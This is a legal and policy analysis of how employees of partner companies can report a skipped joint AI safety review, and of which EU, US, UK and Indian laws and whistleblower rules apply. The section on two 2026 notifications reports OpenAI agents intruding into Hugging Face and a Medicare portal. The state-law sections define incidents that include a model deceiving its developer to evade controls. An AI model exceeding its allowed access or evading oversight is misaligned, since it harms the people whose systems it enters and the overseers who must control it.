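If the model came from Anthropic, Meera would have fewer options. Anthropic's December 2025 policy is for people who work for the company, and it covers breaches of the RSP. A review that Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed on might not be part of the RSP.

An employee of a partner company could write to Anthropic's address for users to report safety issues and "jailbreaks", or use its form for security weaknesses if she had found one. A message to that address about a missing approval might reach the right person. But Anthropic has not published how reports sent there would get to whoever oversees launches with partners, so she can't tell whether hers would.

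#### At Google and Amazon

An engineer at Google who saw such a test of an Anthropic model could report it through the channels in Google's Code of Conduct and would be covered by its no-retaliation clause. There is no public process for passing that report from Google to Anthropic. An Amazon engineer has no clear place to start, because Amazon has no evident public policy on AI safety concerns. Presumably the engineer would report to a manager or a general ethics contact, and the report would stay there until Amazon chose to pass it on.

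#### From the developer's side

An OpenAI engineer who heard about Meera's flight would have a clearer way to report it than she does. OpenAI's policy covers both the engineer and the subject, and Microsoft's portal accepts reports from anyone. Some OpenAI employees were in roughly this position in 2022, when they believed Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in Bing, but OpenAI did not introduce its Integrity Line until April 2024.

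Using Microsoft's portal could still be risky for the engineer. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements forbid staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and a message to Microsoft about an unreleased model may not be protected. OpenAI is less likely to object in this case because Microsoft would already have the model, but the engineer would be safer reporting to OpenAI's Compliance team and asking it to call Microsoft.

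## Legal duties to pass safety information between companies

If a live test at Microsoft begins without the agreed review, company policy leaves it largely to Microsoft to decide whether to tell OpenAI. As of December 2026, no AI rule in force in the European Union, California or India appears to require a partner to tell a developer that somebody skipped a review. Most duties under these rules require the developer to inform a regulator, and most begin only after something has gone badly wrong. A contract could require more, but Microsoft and OpenAI have not published theirs.

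### The European Union

The EU's AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" if it uses a system in its work. When Microsoft builds a search chatbot on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider of the model and Microsoft is the provider of the chatbot, which the Act also calls a "downstream provider".

Article 53 requires the developer to give downstream providers up-to-date documentation, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own obligations. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* adds detail on this documentation. The code is voluntary, but a developer that has signed it must normally answer a downstream provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days. Article 53 does not require information to flow the other way, so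 Microsoft can ask OpenAI about a model's limits but has no duty under the article to tell OpenAI how the chatbot treats its users.

Article 55 covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The EU presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

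A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes, in the definition that the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The guidance may not help much with models like OpenAI's. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance covers only Article 73, a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and not Article 55.

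The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory then provides updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

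Signatories must also search for incidents that other people have noticed, by reviewing media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Such a search could turn up a thread like Deepa Gupta's on Microsoft's forum about a rude chatbot. Signatories must tell downstream companies, users and other third parties about any direct channel for reporting incidents to the signatory or to the authorities, but the code does not oblige downstream companies to use it. Microsoft has also signed the code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, but its incident duties as a signatory cover its own models, not OpenAI's.

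The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report near misses only as part of a pattern that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident. A near miss alone has no reporting deadline.

Signatories to the code must send the AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report describes the model, the company's assessment of systemic risks and what it has done about them.

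These rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer may decline to sign the code and show another way that it complies with the Act.

Article 26 comes closest in the Act to requiring deployers to report back to the developer. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Even if nobody has been hurt, a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system.

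But Article 26 imposes this duty only for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants, and it is not yet in force. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement does not cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which are in a different chapter.

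### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. Only California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some of SB 315's duties start a year later.

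All three laws bind the company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A partner that only runs or resells the model has no duty to report an incident. It is less clear whether a partner that fine-tunes the model has this duty, because the calculations used in fine-tuning count towards the threshold, and the definitions do not settle whether the partner must also count the developer's earlier training.

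The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changes or removes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model and a person dies or is injured
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

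A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping control. Most faults that a product team finds fall far below this threshold.

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require a report within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois will also allow 72 hours, but a developer there must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk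 of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of these laws requires the developer to warn its partners. The reports are also exempt from public records laws, so a Microsoft engineer could not request a copy of a report OpenAI had filed. Members of the public, including partner staff, may report a critical safety incident themselves. The California office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

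The laws also require some disclosure when nothing has gone wrong. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. If the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers of that size must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before deciding to deploy. Illinois will require this framework from 2028.

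The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will also require large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. An auditor could therefore expose a skipped review even if the model had hurt no one, though perhaps many months later.

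### A data-protection duty between companies

European data-protection law has a kind of duty that AI law mostly lacks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A shop that stores its customer list with a cloud company is a controller, and the cloud company is its processor.

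Under Article 33(2) of the GDPR, a processor must notify the controller "without undue delay" after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. Such a breach is a security failure that leads to, for example, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The processor does not have to assess the risk to people. The controller does that, and it must tell the data protection authority about the breach unless a risk is unlikely. The regulation as adopted normally gives the controller 72 hours to do so.

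This division of work suits cases where one company sees the fault and another knows what it means. An engineer at the cloud company may find that a stranger has copied a file but not know whether it contains sensitive information. She still has to make sure the shop hears about it. An authority can fine a processor that stays silent up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

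The rule works partly because the event is fairly easy to recognise and each company knows its role. A skipped AI review is harder to define, because people inside one company can disagree about whether a model needed a review at all, as they did over GPT-4 Turbo.

### India's advisories

India has come closest to requiring a company to approach the government before a small test. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label the output as possibly unreliable.

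The ministry replaced this advisory two weeks later. The 15 March version dropped the need for permission but kept the label, and suggested a pop-up to warn users about the problem. Neither version is a statute, and it is doubtful how far the ministry could enforce either.

No later rule appears to have restored the permission requirement, and the government's November 2025 AI governance guidelines are voluntary. A binding direction from 2022 requires companies to report many kinds of cyber incident to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, within six hours of noticing them. The direction covers attacks and security failures, so a chatbot that insults people would not normally count.

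### The Indian test under today's rules

The table applies each rule to a hypothetical repeat of the 2022 test, held today in each of these jurisdictions. A partner shows a small share of its search users an unreleased model from another company, without review by the joint safety board. Some users complain of insults and false answers, but nobody is seriously hurt.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026 | Does the test trigger it? |
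|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developer to downstream providers | Supplying a general-purpose model | Documentation kept up to date; 14 days for further requests under the code | Yes | Probably, but the developer informs the partner |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes | No |
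| EU code, incidents | Signatory to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes, for signatories | No |
| EU code, Model Report | Signatory to the AI Office | Placing a model on the market | Beforehand | Yes, for signatories | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer to the provider and authorities | Serious incident or risk from a high-risk system | Immediately for an incident; without undue delay for a risk | No, from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | No |
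| California SB 53, incidents | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority in imminent danger | Yes | No |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Developer to the public | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | By deployment | Yes | Possibly |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority in imminent danger | No, from 1 January 2027 | No |
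| Illinois SB 315, incidents | Developer to the emergency management agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority in imminent danger | No, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor to controller | Personal data breach | Without undue delay | Yes | No |
| India's advisory of 15 March 2024 | Platform to users | Offering an under-tested or unreliable model | Beforehand | Uncertain legal force | Yes |

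None of the duties triggered by harm cover the test. A rude answer could in theory seriously harm somebody's mental health, which the EU code covers, but the complaints from India do not describe such harm. The American thresholds are much higher. The deception trigger requires no injury, but it concerns what a model does to its developer and would not cover a partner that skipped a review.

Whether these laws apply also depends on how much computation was used to train the model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below that of the three states. GPT-4 would therefore probably fall outside the American laws, so a flagship model from 2026 is a fairer comparison.

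In Europe, the duty most likely to matter is submitting a Model Report. The AI Act has exemptions for research and development, including one for AI made solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But its general exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company could hardly rely on it for a live search test. If supplying the model for that test placed it on the market, the AI Office should have received a Model Report beforehand.

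The developer might say it gave the partner the model only for development and knew nothing of the live test. It would then be unclear which company had placed the model on the market. The AI Office might not notice the missing report, since it would first have to learn that a few thousand people were using an unannounced model.

A similar argument would arise in California. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A partner could describe the flight as an evaluation, though the model was answering search users' real questions, which looks much more like use. The law also puts the duty to publish on the developer, even if only the partner knew that the test had begun.

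A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty in California even if nobody is hurt. The penalty could apply to a skipped review if the framework required that review, but the framework might not mention a joint board with one partner.

A developer might also say publicly that it had followed its framework when a partner had bypassed the review. The law forbids materially false statements about this, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose partner had told it nothing would have a good defence. The partner would have broken no duty under this law by keeping quiet, which is a considerable gap.

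The GDPR rule would not apply, because insulting a user is not a breach of security. If the chatbot had shown one person's private conversation to another, OpenAI would have had to notify Microsoft, presumably the controller of Bing users' data, only if OpenAI processed that data on Microsoft's behalf. That might not be the case if the model ran on Microsoft's own servers.

India's current advisory would call for a label on the chatbot warning that its answers might be unreliable. In 2022, that label would have been useful to users, but it would not have alerted OpenAI or the DSB that the test was running. The 1 March 2024 version would have gone further, at least on paper, by requiring Microsoft to ask the government first.

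There is a reasonable case for requiring reports only after harm occurs. A regulator that received a report of every late approval could miss the few that mattered, and people can agree more easily that someone has died than that a review was necessary. But the partner's staff are often most useful before anyone is harmed, when the developer can still stop the test. A law could require the partner to notify only the developer, as the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller, and let the developer decide whether the regulator needs to know. That would spare the regulator most of the reports, but it would not help if the developer also wanted the launch to go ahead.

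### Two notifications in 2026

A case from July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly news of an AI incident moves between organisations. OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

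The other case took longer. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was at least ten weeks after the access, and between ten days and nearly six weeks after OpenAI learned of it.

The five-day limit in the EU code is a useful comparison, although it is uncertain whether either event was a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the code. For Hugging Face, the five days would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement, not on the day of the attack. For Medicare, they would have ended before 10 September, whichever day in August OpenAI found out. The code would have required a report to the AI Office, not to Hugging Face or Australia.

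California's law fits these events even less well. Unless somebody was physically injured or the damage was enormous, OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents had deceived the company to escape its controls and had materially increased a catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The two cases show that a developer can be slow to discover what its own model has done on other people's computers, and a deadline counted from awareness does not shorten that delay. The dates do not indicate how fast Microsoft would warn OpenAI about a problem in Bing, because neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was a partner deploying the model involved. Partners have contracts and engineers who already talk to each other, which ought to make a warning quicker, but they may also share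 an interest in keeping a launch on schedule.

The victim of an intrusion at least has a reason to investigate, but users in India who got a strange answer from a search engine had no reason to suspect that a safety board had not yet reviewed the model.

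## Whether the law protects a report about another company

An engineer at a partner company rarely has a duty to report a skipped review that harmed nobody, but she may decide to report it anyway. She then needs to know whether her employer can dismiss her for it. Whistleblower laws are mostly written for workers who report their own employer. If she reports another company, her protection depends on whether the law covers that company's conduct and the subject of her report, and whether she made it to a recipient the law recognises.

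Suppose the developer's managers release a new model without the joint review both companies had agreed to in writing. Meera, the invented engineer, works for the partner and writes to the developer's directors and, when nobody answers, to a regulator. Her employer finds out and dismisses her. Whether she could challenge the dismissal depends a great deal on where she works.

### The European Union

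The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (EUR-Lex, 2019), protects people who report "information on breaches". Article 5(2) defines this to include reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen, whether in the reporter's own organisation or "in another organisation with which the reporting person is or was in contact" through work. An engineer who exchanges test results with a developer is clearly in contact with it through work.

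To count as a breach, conduct must be unlawful or defeat the purpose of EU rules, in an area the directive covers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of that Act. This protection starts on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

Choosing who should receive the report is harder. The directive protects internal reports, reports to a competent authority and, under stricter conditions, public disclosures. It defines internal reporting as communication "within a legal entity". A company with at least 50 workers must provide a reporting channel for them. It may, but need not, open that channel to others, including people who work under its contractors and suppliers. A letter from a partner's engineer to the developer's directors may therefore not count as internal reporting.

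A partner's engineer may report straight to an authority without trying an internal channel first. Reports to EU bodies receive the same protection as reports to national authorities, so the AI Office is an obvious choice. The European Commission opened a reporting tool there in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes it as being for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models or certain AI systems, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They may stay anonymous. The engineer is professionally connected to the developer in the ordinary sense, but she would be safer if the Commission explicitly listed partner staff.

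People who used the AI Office's whistleblower tool before August 2026 risked retaliation without this legal protection, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a separate AI Office channel for downstream providers. Microsoft could use that channel as a company, but only if its managers wanted to.

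The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report was the reason, and whoever harmed her must prove otherwise. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, show why this matters with a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

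Transfers to other duties also count as retaliation, so the directive might help an engineer whose employer took her off a project because the developer complained about her. But a directive takes effect through each member state's legislation, and national courts may differ on the details.

### The United Kingdom

British law covers reports about another company more directly. Section 43C of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a disclosure to someone other than the employer if the worker reasonably believes the failure relates "solely or mainly" to that person's conduct, or to a matter for which that person has legal responsibility.

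The word "mainly" could cause problems when two companies share a review. Meera can write to the developer if it ignored the review. But if her own employer launched the product without waiting for the reviewers, the failure is probably her employer's, and her letter to the developer may not be protected.

An employer can largely remove this difficulty by authorising a procedure for reporting to an outsider. Under the same section, a worker who uses that procedure counts as having told her employer. If Microsoft gave its British staff written permission to use OpenAI's hotline, they would not have to work out which company was mainly at fault. Had British law applied to him, Shane Jones could have argued that Microsoft authorised such a procedure when it encouraged him to take his complaint about DALL-E 3 to OpenAI.

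To be protected, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show a listed failure and that disclosing it is in the public interest, according to the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator (FCA). The listed failures include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to anyone's health or safety. A danger need not be illegal, which is useful for AI because a dangerous deployment may break no law. The failure may also occur outside the United Kingdom.

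Section 43F covers a report to a regulator only if the regulator is "prescribed", meaning on a government list, and the matter falls within its field. Meera must also reasonably believe that what she reports is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so she would have to guess whether a skipped review fell to, say, the data protection authority. If she guessed wrong, she might have to rely on the Act's stricter rules for wider disclosures.

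### The United States

American law has no general protection for private-sector workers who report wrongdoing, only many narrow ones. The best known for employees of listed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, and other federal offences involving fraud against shareholders.

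At least one court has applied the section to another company's conduct. JPMorgan Chase dismissed Jennifer Sharkey in 2009, about a week after she formally recommended that the bank drop a client she suspected of fraud or money laundering. In her lawsuit, Judge Robert Sweet read the Act as protecting employees who report fraud by third parties such as clients and business partners, according to The Employment Law Group's *Federal Judge Interprets SOX to Protect Whistleblowers Who Report Fraud*.

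The trial court later ruled against Sharkey, partly because her complaints did not relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed kind of fraud. The appeals court had since abandoned that test as too strict, and it sent the case back (Second Circuit's *Sharkey v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co* (2014)). A jury awarded her $1.126 million in November 2017, according to her lawyers (Wigdor LLP's *$1.126 Million Jury Verdict in Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Retaliation Lawsuit Against JPMorgan Chase*), but a judge appears to have thrown out the award the following year. The 2014 order did not decide whether the law protects reports about third parties, so other courts are free to disagree with Sweet.

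Even on Sweet's reading, the report has to be about fraud. A dangerous model is not fraud in itself, but there might be fraud if executives had falsely assured investors that every model went through review. The Act also covers only reports made to federal agencies, Congress, or people with the right authority at the worker's own company, which excludes reports to another company's directors.

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to employers, so a developer could not use its own agreement with a partner's engineer to keep her from contacting the SEC about such a violation, but the rule gives her no right to contact anyone else.

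#### California's SB 53

SB 53 also has a whistleblower section, in force since January 2026. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a violation of the Act's safety rules, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

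This section does not help Meera, because she is not the developer's employee. It would help her little even if her own employer also trained frontier models, as Google does, because it covers a developer's own activities and violations, not another company's. Outside testers are in a similar position. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Yet developers often hire contractors for red-teaming, as the research organisation LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

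Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and report on its use to their directors every quarter. An OpenAI safety engineer's complaint about a skipped review should therefore reach the directors even if her managers object, but the section doesn't require the same for a complaint from a Microsoft employee.

California's older general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful to a partner's engineer. It protects any employee who reports to a government agency what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it for employees who are not "covered". The violation probably does not have to be her employer's. But the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company of Microsoft's size, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat.

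New York's statute protects reports about dangers to the public as well as illegal acts, and it includes contractors. But it covers the employer's own practices, so it is less suited to reports by a partner company's staff about a developer.

#### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps, but according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

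In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of the bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In November, lawmakers were still circulating chip-export provisions for the final bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the amendment may still have a chance.

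The bill would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have applied this standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. Microsoft and Amazon would presumably count as AI companies, since both build their own models. It is less clear whether their staff could rely on the bill when the danger came from another company's model.

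### India

Indian law gives a partner's engineer very little protection. Section 177 of the Companies Act 2013 requires listed companies, and some others that take public deposits or borrow heavily from banks, to set up a "vigil mechanism" through which directors and employees can report genuine concerns. The company must protect those who use the mechanism from victimisation and, in suitable cases, let them approach the chair of its audit committee directly.

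The mechanism belongs to the engineer's own employer. She could probably use it to report a developer's conduct, since "genuine concerns" is a broad phrase, but the section doesn't protect her if she writes to the developer. Many engineers in Bengaluru and Hyderabad work for unlisted subsidiaries of American companies, and those subsidiaries may not have to set up the mechanism.

The Whistle Blowers Protection Act 2014 would not cover a private developer's launch, because it deals with corruption and abuse of power by public servants. The government also does not appear to have brought the Act into force.

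### When a voluntary review becomes a legal matter

Most of these statutes protect a report only if it concerns a breach of law. The joint Microsoft–OpenAI review was voluntary, so a person who reports that the companies skipped it has not necessarily reported a breach.

California comes closest to giving a company's promises the force of law. According to LawAI, a large developer violates the state's statute if it fails to follow its published safety framework, and any employee may report the violation. Skipping a joint review therefore breaks the statute if the framework promises that review, but probably doesn't if only a private contract requires it.

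The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves them some choice of method. A skipped joint review could be evidence that nobody did the assessment. The developer might answer that its own staff did it thoroughly, and an engineer at another company would seldom know whether that was true. The directive helps her somewhat, because it also covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules and requires only that she have reasonable grounds for her belief.

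British law may be the most generous, because it covers reports of breached legal obligations, including those created by contract. An engineer who had seen the clause requiring a joint review could reasonably believe that the developer had breached it, but she would also have to believe that reporting the breach was in the public interest. Reporting a missing signature on a harmless update might not meet that test.

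If voluntary promises gain legal force, companies may make vaguer ones. A developer's lawyers can replace "a joint board must approve every model" with "we consult partners where appropriate". Laws that require a published framework only partly limit this risk, because the developer still writes the framework.

### Meera's two letters

The table assumes that the developer skipped the review, that Meera honestly and reasonably believes this, and that nobody has been hurt. For the United States, it also assumes that she works in California.

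| Where she works | Letter to the developer's directors | Report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Uncertain. The directive covers the developer's conduct, but her letter may not count as internal reporting | Probably protected if she reports to the AI Office and has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Probably protected, if the failure was mainly the developer's and she reasonably believed that telling the directors was in the public interest | Uncertain, because no listed body is clearly responsible for AI |
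| California | Probably not protected. The directors have no authority over her and work for another company | Probably protected if she tells the attorney general and reasonably believes that the developer broke its published framework; otherwise doubtful |
| India | Almost certainly not protected by a whistleblower law | Almost certainly not protected by a whistleblower law |

In the EU and California, Meera would be safer writing to the regulator before the developer. If she wrote to the developer first, her employer might dismiss her, and a later report to the regulator would not protect her against that dismissal. But the developer's directors could halt the launch the same afternoon, while a regulator may take weeks to understand the complaint.

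The results change if Meera's own employer skipped the review. California law would then protect her if she reported a suspected violation of law to her managers, but in Britain it would become doubtful whether her letter to the developer was protected. The EU result stays much the same because the directive covers both organisations.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to stop each other's staff from talking freely. A partner's engineer may know an unreleased model's design, price or launch date. A developer that expected leaks would show its partners less, so fewer people outside the developer could notice a fault.

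Security findings need even more care. If an engineer publishes a working way around a model's safeguards before anyone has fixed it, she may cause the harm she is worried about. She may also accuse the developer wrongly, since an approval missing from her company's files may exist in the developer's. A false public accusation could damage a company that had done everything it promised.

These are strong arguments against going straight to the press, but weaker ones against telling a regulator in confidence. Under the EU directive, a worker who properly reports a breach does not violate her confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the information was necessary to reveal it. The authority must keep her identity confidential and may use trade secrets only as far as it needs to follow up on the report. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly report false information,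 which gives companies some protection against malicious reports.

American federal law has a similar rule for trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies no matter whose secret it is. But because it requires a suspected violation, it may not cover a report about a purely voluntary review, which is also a difficulty with the other protections.

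Some information is risky to report even in confidence. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and British law does not protect a disclosure if making it is a crime. An engineer would need legal advice before sending a foreign authority technical details of a model under American export controls, as Mythos 5 was for a time in 2026.

Confidential reporting also requires a regulator with the authority to act on the report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk unless somebody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The developer's directors can act without proof of a violation. If the fault is in an unreleased model, they already have most of the confidential information involved, so a partner's engineer who writes to them reveals little that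 her employer's contract with the developer was meant to protect, except perhaps her employer's own plans.

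## How aviation, nuclear power and medicines handle reports between companies

An engineer who warns another company about an AI model usually has no duty to do so and often has no legal protection. In aviation, nuclear power and medicines, American federal rules require some companies to pass safety information to each other. These industries also depend on many suppliers, and the company that notices a fault often isn't the one that can correct it.

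The regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table compares their main rules on reports between companies as of summer 2026.

| | Aviation (14 CFR 5.57) | Nuclear power (10 CFR Part 21) | Medicines (21 CFR 314.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hazard in the operating environment | A defect or breach of the rules that could create a substantial safety hazard | A serious and unexpected harmful event in a patient |
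| Who must report | Airlines, some smaller operators and certified manufacturers | Plant owners, builders and suppliers of safety-related parts | The company that holds the approval, and others named on the label |
| Recipient | Any company that contributes to safety and could reduce the risk | The NRC, or the purchasers if a supplier cannot evaluate the fault | The FDA, or the approval holder |
| Deadline | None stated | Two days after a senior officer learns of the defect; five working days to tell purchasers | 15 calendar days to the FDA; five to the approval holder |
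| Penalty | None in the rule itself; the FAA can fine companies or suspend certificates | Civil penalties, including for directors; criminal penalties for wilful violations | Withdrawal of the drug's approval |
| Protection for a supplier's employees | Yes, for reports to their employer or the federal government | Yes, for employees of contractors and subcontractors | None in the rule |

### Aviation

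Airlines and certain other aviation companies must run a safety management system, an organised way to find hazards and reduce their risks. Under section 5.57, a company that identifies a hazard must notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, could deal with it. An interfacing person is one that contributes to the safety of the company's aviation products or services. An airline whose pilots keep getting a false warning from a cockpit display would presumably have to tell the display's maker.

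*Safety Management Systems*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of these rules, defines a hazard as a condition or object that "could foreseeably cause or contribute to" an incident or accident, so something can count as a hazard before anyone is hurt. The notice goes directly to the other company, and section 5.57 does not require a copy for the FAA.

The duty applies to manufacturers such as Boeing that hold FAA certificates for both the design and the production of an aircraft. They have until 28 May 2027 to put their systems in place. A company that makes parts for Boeing under Boeing's certificates does not have this duty, so Boeing might have to warn a supplier about a hazard when the supplier would not have to warn Boeing.

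Each company with a safety management system must let its employees report hazards confidentially and without fear of reprisal. It must also investigate hazard notices from outside the company. A manufacturer must therefore investigate a notice from a supplier's mechanic, but its promise of confidentiality covers only its own employees.

The industry also has its own whistleblower law, AIR21. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces it, as OSHA (2023) explained when it acted for a dismissed mechanic. Since a 2020 amendment, AIR21 has covered employees of a manufacturer's suppliers. But it protects information that workers give to their employer or the federal government, and Boeing is not the employer of a supplier's mechanic. Advocates quoted by Whistleblower Network News say the Labor Department has too few staff to meet the law's 60-day limit for handling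 complaints.

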